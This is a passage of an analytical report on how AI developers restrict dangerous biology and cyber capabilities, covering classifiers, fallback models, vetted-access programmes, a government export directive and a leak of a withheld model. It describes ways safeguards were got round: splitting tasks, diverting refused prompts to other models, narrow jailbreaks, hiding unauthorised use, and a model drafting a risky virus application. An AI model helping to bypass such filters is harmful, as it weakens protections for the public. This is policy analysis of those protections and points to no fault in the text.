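In the other cases the classifiers mostly let the work through. Anthropic says this was by design in the venom and toxin projects, because it built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential. These users were professionals working on new compounds. The orthopoxvirus application passed because it dealt with weakening a virus. Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so even a correct identity check on the account holder would not have identified the person making the request.

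Outsiders can't verify much of this. The National (2026) quoted a complaint on X that journalists repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the subject. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reported that the company was running a laboratory and planning drug programmes while preparing to sell shares to the public. But some of its disclosures are embarrassing, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's part in building the fallback. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

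In the same week, Google reported a much cruder attempt, in which someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). A filter can recognise a request like that, but it has far more trouble judging a grant application from a working virologist.

### Identity checks for life scientists

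Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in advanced biology, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It had started moving in that direction before it published the cases. When it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most powerful model, it blocked almost all biology questions.

Anthropic gave a firmer reason for its biology safeguards in 2026 than in 2025, when it had been unable to rule out a danger from Opus 4. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) says Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. This is a claim about marginal risk, but the post gives no figures for it.

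The same post announced a narrower filter. When the original filter blocked a question, the system passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, the narrower filter reduced these switches by about 85%. This figure measures convenience for harmless users, such as people asking about their blood tests, rather than how much misuse the filter stops. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had drafted the orthopoxvirus application.

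Professional biologists therefore lost the most. Before 2026 their options were limited and inconsistent. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gave researchers free credits but no exemption from its usage policy. In a later round of grants for rare-disease research, approved projects could receive exemptions from the biology classifiers. On August 27 the company confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus-class models for the time being. It also said that the first participants had joined a new access programme it was developing with the US government. In September it promised to open enrolment to scientists soon.

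Anthropic has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as the company's most capable for life-science research and as available only to vetted organisations. Unlike the 2025 filters, which screened the content of requests, the programme also takes into account who the user is.

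Such checks should help with disguised requests that get past a classifier. A toxicologist at a known hospital and an anonymous account with a random email address may ask the same question, and the developer can now treat them differently. But several users in Anthropic's cases would have passed a check that they were real scientists. The bird-flu researcher worked in what the company calls "a credible institutional context". The checks therefore have to cover the institution, its country and its sponsors, and they may shut out honest scientists because of where they work.

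People who were never approved can also gain access to an approved account. In one of the hacking cases that Anthropic published alongside the biology ones, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks. Anthropic considers some data retention necessary to detect this kind of misuse. Yet in September it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it could offer a system that keeps the records under the customer's control. Businesses have good reasons to want that privacy, but the chikungunya platform had used the same kind of arrangement to hide its content.

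### Whether the risk fell

The 2025 decisions do well on openness by the earlier checklist. Both companies announced the restriction, gave their reasons and admitted their uncertainty. There is much less evidence about the effect on total risk.

Anthropic's planning exercise gives a rough upper limit on what the filters on Opus 4 could achieve. Without safeguards, Opus 4 added 38 percentage points to the score that people reached with the internet alone. Sonnet 4, under its weaker protections, added 17. If a blocked user switched to Sonnet 4 and got past its refusals, the filters on Opus 4 would have removed at most 21 points. Each average has a wide margin of error, 11 to 13 points, and the exercise didn't test Opus 4 with its filters on. It also didn't compare Opus 4 with the best model available from a competitor, which is where the chikungunya platform sent its refused prompts.

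Anthropic reported no attack, so there is no count of harm to compare before and after the safeguards. Its detections are a poor substitute. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without an earlier search of the same kind, that number can't show a trend, and it leaves out activity on other companies' models.

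The bird-flu researcher probably got less help because of the filters, if Anthropic's assessment of the weaker models is right. Whether the chikungunya group also got less help depends on how the other models responded to the diverted prompts. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies, whose records could show whether the researchers got the same help from another supplier.

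## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from the public, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not release it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This was more restrictive than its approach to Opus 4 in 2025, which it released to the public with a filter for one narrow subject.

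None of Anthropic's written rules required it to withhold the model. Its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on the model, states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe low for the dangers the policy does cover. It says it withheld the model largely because of the model's hacking ability.

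### What the tests found

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding flaws but rarely wrote working exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic's security researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), calls Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits one of the main reasons for its limited release. The researchers worried most that the model could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

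In one test, the model had to write exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. Nearly every successful run relied on the same two flaws, although the model still beat its predecessors after Anthropic removed them.

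The researchers also let the model search current software for unreported flaws. Carlini and colleagues say it found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000 in total, which many criminal groups could afford. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

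Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. For some flaws, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, so that readers can later check that the report existed in April.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provided independent evidence. Its main test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack. The table also includes results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May,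 which cover a second simulation involving industrial control systems.

| Model | 32-step company network | Industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts (average 16 steps) | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, version in the April report | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) | not completed |
| GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, version in the May report | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

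With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance, but the industrial result also suggests a real difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's partners had the stronger version from April 7, not from May, while AISI first tested an early internal version. AISI's first report therefore probably understated what those partners could do.

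Both simulations were easier than attacking a well-run company because they had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. Anthropic reported that, in a separate outside test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

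Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Epoch AI thought the advance in finding flaws was much less clear. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools he had already used.

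By the standard of marginal risk, Anthropic had a stronger case for withholding the model's ability to write exploits than its ability to find flaws, because attackers could already get much of the latter elsewhere.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic calls the access programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Digital Today counts the US government among the first 50 partners.

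The price was $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Few partners would have paid these prices at first, because Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* committed up to $100 million in free credits. Anthropic also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use with classifiers that sorted risky requests into three groups:

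- **Prohibited use**, such as writing a computer worm, which almost never has a harmless purpose.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as writing exploits, which defenders sometimes need to do.
- **Dual use**, such as looking for flaws, which is usually harmless.

The classifiers did not block any of these requests, because Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to have the model's full abilities. For models on general release, it planned to block the first group and much of the second. Anthropic kept its biology filters on, even for Glasswing partners, but in cybersecurity it relied almost entirely on restricting who could use the model.

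On June 2 Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Under Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an organisation qualified only if a successful attack on its software could be catastrophic, and it had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new countries were friendly to the United States, such as Canada, Germany, India and Japan, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

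Anthropic expected to widen access much further, since it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At that scale, the company would no longer be able to rely on knowing each partner well.

### What the partners found and fixed

By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a new version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

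The total of 10,000 is hard to verify because companies normally keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install the fix. But public records do show an increase. Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI found that the number of published high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers only flaws of high or critical severity.

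| Stage, as of May 22 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that were also high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reports sent to maintainers (some without a human check) | 530 |
| Known fixes | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, a good result for an automated search. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 reports, but in a larger sample in May they confirmed only 62% as high or critical. The April sample probably made the ratings look more reliable than they were.

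The fixes came much more slowly. Based on the share of flaws that had been confirmed, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of those already found in open-source software to be real and serious. The 75 known fixes are about 2% of that number. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for flaws of every severity as 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 known fixes.

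Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun and that it had probably missed some fixes. But it also acknowledged that writing fixes was a bottleneck. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. A flaw remains useful to attackers until users install the fix, so the number of flaws found greatly overstates how much safer users had become.

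It's also unclear how much of the benefit required a restricted model. Epoch AI notes that spending on the search for flaws rose sharply at the same time, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Anthropic's own figures offer some support for this. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws. They were repairing their own code, which is much quicker than waiting for a volunteer to do it.

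Withholding Mythos Preview could still have given these defenders more time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without adequate safeguards. How much the delay helps depends on how many fixes people install before those models are released, and on whether attackers were already finding the same flaws with other models. Neither the partners' figures nor Anthropic's can show whether attackers were doing so.

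### Did the test results cause the restriction?

Some critics suspected that Anthropic withheld the model because it was too expensive to run. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a Reddit user who also wondered whether the model was much good at anything except finding flaws.

The price gives some support to the argument about cost. Anthropic now charges $8 and $40 per million tokens for the latest version, Mythos 5.2, about a third of the launch price. The original may have been costly to run, though a company can set a high price for other reasons. But high running costs explain a high price better than they explain a refusal to sell, because Anthropic could have let anyone pay the $125 launch price if cost had been the only problem.

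A shortage of computing capacity is a more plausible explanation, because a company that can't serve everyone has to turn some customers away. But it would not explain why Anthropic limited its partners to security work, or why it still vets customers for Mythos models after cutting the price by two-thirds. A shortage may still have made the decision easier. To measure its influence, outsiders would need to know how much spare capacity Anthropic had in April.

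Others saw the restriction as publicity. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, a competitor, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Reddit users recalled GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI had announced and then held back over safety concerns. Anthropic had reasons to want attention. By the time it expanded Glasswing in June, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*.

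In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but he expected the caution to be justified. He traced the OpenBSD fix in the public code and found a line from three weeks earlier among lines up to 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl, who had recently seen AI-written security reports change from mostly rubbish to mostly real. Those reports came in before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they support his general concern about AI more than the case for restricting this model.

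Critics also objected that GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable as Mythos Preview, yet its launch had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that many of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. On newer and harder tests of exploit writing, the version that partners received clearly outperformed GPT-5.5. A few weeks without known harm after a launch are also weak evidence of safety, since victims may take months to discover an attack.

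Anthropic probably restricted the model mainly because of the test results. They explain its choice of partners and the limit on what partners could do. They are also consistent with its later decision to sell the public a version of its next Mythos model with safeguards against cyber misuse. More computing capacity could also explain that release, so the release alone doesn't show why Anthropic restricted the earlier model. Anthropic could also have enjoyed the publicity while sincerely believing that the model was dangerous.

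### Unauthorised users from the first day

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. The group reached the model through the systems of one of Anthropic's outside contractors. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and on documents its reporters had seen.

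Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays that the group gave the model simple tasks, such as building websites, and avoided anything related to cybersecurity so that Anthropic would not notice them. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they had not used it for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The company had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The account of what the group did with the model comes from Bloomberg, not Anthropic.

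Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group got the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did. More seriously, the group had apparently used it for two weeks without losing access. Anthropic's cyber monitoring looked for dangerous requests, not harmless ones such as building a website. To catch these users, the company would have had to notice that they weren't authorized to use the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests that it learned of the access from someone outside the company.

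If the reports are right, this leak caused little direct harm. The group used the model while it ran on someone else's systems and, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain the model's files. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access, which it could not do if the group had stolen a copy.

### Leaks that nobody reported

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that if a random online forum could get the model, China must already have it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports no evidence for the claim about China. The leak shows that outsiders with modest resources could get access, which makes it more likely that a capable government could too, but it doesn't show that one did.

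One known leak is not enough to work out how many there were. If the public learns of half of all leaks, one known case suggests about two in total, and if it learns of one in ten, about ten. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably differs between groups. The forum users were curious, and one person was willing to talk to a reporter. A criminal gang or an intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the leaks that become public are likely to be among the less dangerous ones.

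The expansion of Glasswing made this uncertainty more important. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in over some period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Anthropic's security requirements may have made the 150 new partners safer than the first 50, but each one still added some risk. Even if the new partners had a chance of only 0.25% each, the chance of at least one outsider getting in across all 200 would be about 58%.

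Stricter checks on partners would not have stopped the known leak, which came through a vendor of the kind Anthropic uses to help develop its models. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described another reported intrusion, in which AI agents reached some of Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The report concerned business systems, so it isn't evidence of a second model leak. But both incidents involved outside suppliers, and an estimate of how many people can reach a restricted model has to include suppliers as well as approved users.

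## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two levels of access

On June 9, 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has safeguard classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those classifiers switched off. Both run from the same files, so Fable has every ability that Mythos has, and only the classifiers keep the public from using the dangerous ones.

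Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers as the first to get Mythos 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

This design lets the public use the model for harmless tasks such as ordinary programming, which the April restriction did not allow. It works only if the filters can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

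### From Fable to a weaker model

Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a browser flaw. Anthropic describes the steps that follow in its technical report on the model:

1. A detector called a probe monitors the calculations inside Fable. It screens all traffic and flags exchanges that look like hacking.
2. A second AI model, trained on examples of cyber misuse, reads the flagged exchange. Its result and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the request.
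3. After a block, the app passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was already on general sale, and tells the user which model is answering.
4. Opus 4.8 has its own, looser filters, so it may answer or refuse.

Software companies that use Fable through the API get no automatic fallback unless they ask for it. Otherwise, they receive a refusal and the category of the problem. Honest developers can use the category to understand the refusal, but an attacker can use it to learn which filter to work around. Developers can then send the refused request to any model they like, as the chikungunya platform did.

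Fable's filters also cover two subjects that have more to do with rival AI companies. One is distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers. The other is building frontier AI models, because Anthropic worries about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards than its own.

The cyber filters block many requests that a defender might reasonably make. Anthropic directed defenders to Opus 4.8 and its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the filters for security teams whose work the company has checked.

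### What a malicious user loses and keeps

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 without Fable's filters, and the results show how much hacking ability a user loses in the fallback.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a full exploit for flaws in an old version of Firefox | 88.4% of attempts | 8.8% |
| Progress towards full exploits of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% of steps | 40% |
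| Finding an unreported flaw that crashes up-to-date open-source software | 80.0% of targets | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% of tasks | 78.1% |

The fallback therefore removes most of the model's advantage in writing exploits, where the gap is widest, but makes much less difference to someone who only wants to find flaws.

A malicious user blocked by Fable 5 can also still use Opus 4.8, which was easier to exploit in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks by splitting them into smaller pieces and starting again after a block. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and on 57% with Opus 4.8 under its normal filters. Most of the tasks were easy enough for older Claude models, so these figures measure the filters more than the models' skill.

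Anthropic doesn't count this as a failure, because anyone could already use Opus 4.8. It claims only that Fable gives no more help with hacking than that model does. This is an argument about marginal risk, and Anthropic set the baseline itself when it released Opus 4.8.

The block may also come late. In the Chrome test, Fable's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, or steps in the model's work. An attacker might get useful help from the stronger model before the switch.

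Anthropic also acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model's files, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

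### How the filters held up before launch

Testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, which here means one that would unlock most hacking tasks at once. No tester had found one by the launch, but several found narrower jailbreaks.

The UK's AISI needed a few hours to get Fable to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack. AISI could not do this reliably for a long attack, and was still working on the method when Fable went on sale. It warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the filters' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

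Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got past the filters to exploit a Firefox flaw after spending five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to obtain ransomware and failed.

Anthropic's public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts, and only two succeeded, both on simpler tasks. This is limited evidence about Fable because participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by similar filters, instead. They also couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. A private contest on Fable had no successes, but it drew only 2,000 submissions.

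Anthropic concluded that breaking the filters was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That seems fair for a universal jailbreak. But a criminal who wants an exploit for one program needs only a narrow jailbreak, and Trajectory Labs had shown that a skilled team could find one in days.

### The order to bar foreign nationals

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive required the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

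Anthropic cut off Americans even though the order did not require it to. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable's filters. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method turned up a few minor flaws that were already public. The company said other generally available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

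Many security experts agreed that the order made little sense. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, attackers who lost access to Fable could get the same help elsewhere, while defenders lost a better tool. Amazon is a major backer of Anthropic, so its research was not fully independent.

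The experts' objection is strong against the technique in the demonstration but weaker against what someone might have done with more time, since AISI had progressed from single answers to parts of an attack within days. The government may also have had evidence it didn't share. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a German security engineer lost access. It is also hard to see why a way past Fable's filters justified cutting off Mythos users, who already had the model with fewer filters.

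Politics may have played a part. The Los Angeles Times article notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute over the use of AI in war, and that the company was suing. But officials had worried about Mythos's hacking ability since the spring, and two weeks after the directive they asked OpenAI to limit a new model too.

In the week before June 30, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved American organisations. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them on both models, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Everyone else regained access from July 1.

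MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. According to Quartz (2026), the company promised designated government partners earlier access to some future models. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The government and Anthropic had disagreed in June about how serious a narrow jailbreak was, and the industry had no shared way to settle the question.

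### What the withdrawal could reveal about displacement

The directive created an accidental experiment. Developers usually choose when to restrict a model, often in response to how people use it, but this order came from outside and removed two models from everyone at once. Both came back less than three weeks later. If misuse had moved to other models, it should have risen there after June 12 and fallen after July 1. A rise alone might be a coincidence, but a rise and a fall that matched both dates would be much harder to attribute to chance.

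The period before the withdrawal is too short for a good comparison, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and many people were just trying it out. The period after its return is longer, but Fable came back with stricter filters, so it was not quite the same product.

Fable's filters already blocked most hacking requests, so when the model was withdrawn, malicious users lost only the help that got past those filters. Most of the people who had to find another model were probably doing ordinary work, so where they went would show how easily people switch models, but not whether any harm moved too.

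Anthropic has some of the data needed to study this. It could check whether the accounts that Fable blocked for hacking requests between June 9 and 12 later sent similar requests to Opus 4.8. The company required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so it should still have had those records when Fable returned. To trace people who left Claude altogether, other developers would have to compare the number of hacking requests they detected before, during and after the withdrawal. Services that sell access to several companies' models could follow the same customer from one model to another.

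These records would still miss anyone who moved to an open-weight model. To measure harm, researchers would also need the dates of actual attacks and evidence of which model the attackers used.

The effect on defenders should be easier to measure. Organisations with Mythos 5 could publish how many flaws they found and fixed each week. Because the approved American organisations regained access before everyone else, the others could be a comparison group. If the Americans' output recovered first, that would suggest Mythos 5 was making them more productive. But the gap lasted only about a week, and some partners may have gone back to Mythos Preview, so only a large effect would be detectable.

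### Fewer blocks since the launch

According to Forrester, Anthropic said at launch that the fallback would occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. However, the affected users were often professionals who ran into the filters repeatedly. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad. RANE (2026) reported that after the government lifted its controls, Fable also began to fall back during some routine coding and debugging tasks.

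Anthropic has since loosened the filters. It narrowed the biology filter in August. With version 5.1, released on September 1, it let everyone use the model to search source code for flaws, a task that closely resembles the request behind the June directive. It said this version blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though it was still cautious and blocked more of them than Opus 5 did.

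Version 5.2 followed in November. In Anthropic's early testing, it produced about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. The 55% figure can't be combined with the 5% from June, because one counts blocks and the other counts sessions, and Anthropic changed the filters several times in between.

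Anthropic says the filters in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. This is possible because a more accurate filter can let more harmless requests through without letting more attackers through. But the fall in blocks is not evidence for it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 blocks in 5.1 stopped a real attacker. With 55% fewer blocks, 450 would remain, and those could stop all 20 attackers or none.

Help Net Security names AISI, METR and the company Frontier Design as outside testers of version 5.2, but says they tested the underlying model, not its filters. The outside tests from June covered an older version of the filters. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak for version 5.1, which is reassuring but doesn't show how 5.2 compares. To check the claim, an outside tester would need to run the same attacks on both versions, with the same time and tools, and publish both success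 rates. Ideally the tester would also try new attacks, since Anthropic may have trained the newer filter on the old ones.

### Filters, not ability, now separate the tiers

In June, Fable was the only publicly available Claude model with Mythos-level hacking ability, and filters restricted its use. By November, Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, also had that ability, again restricted by filters. The scores below come from a table that Anthropic published with version 5.2.

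| Test | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 67.6% | 61.7% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding published flaws again) | 81.3% | 78.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 82.6% | 79.1% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests, but Anthropic ran them itself and the differences are fairly small, so it is safer to call the two models about equal. The public therefore already uses a model with roughly the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations in Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 is ahead again, but its lead may not last any longer than Mythos 5.1's did.

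This makes the filters on Opus 5.5 as important as those on Fable. It may also explain why Anthropic changed where it sends blocked requests. At launch, they went to the most recent Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, blocked biology questions now go to Opus 5, while cybersecurity ones still go to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had kept its original rule, a hacker's blocked requests would now go to a fallback model about as capable as Mythos 5.1, and only the fallback model's own filters could stop them.

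Anthropic has changed its vetting to match, and its Cyber Verification Program now covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and future models. A security team that passes the check gets more permissive filters on whichever of these models it uses, so approval no longer depends on access to one special model.

Some customers can use Mythos 5.2 without passing that check. Claude Security, a product for businesses with a Claude Enterprise contract, uses the model to scan code for flaws and track whether customers fix them. Customers can't make any request they like, as they could with direct access to Mythos, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Unless Anthropic checks who maintains the code, a customer could scan someone else's open-source software and keep the results.

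Monitoring is another possible weak point. As with Fable 5.1, Anthropic temporarily lets some Mythos 5.2 customers keep zero data retention, including eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program. These customers have some of the most permissive filters and leave Anthropic the fewest records to examine, so the initial identity check has to be especially reliable.

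## OpenAI's identity checks for cybersecurity users

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The same day, it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes safeguards for people who prove who they are and what they need the model for. Everyone else got the model with filters that could interrupt ordinary security work.

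OpenAI has since expanded the programme into tiers under the name Daybreak, which admits individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. With that many users, OpenAI has to rely on a standard procedure.

### Why OpenAI checks users

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A filter can't distinguish a defender from an attacker from the request alone, but if OpenAI knows who is asking, it can answer a security engineer and refuse an anonymous account.

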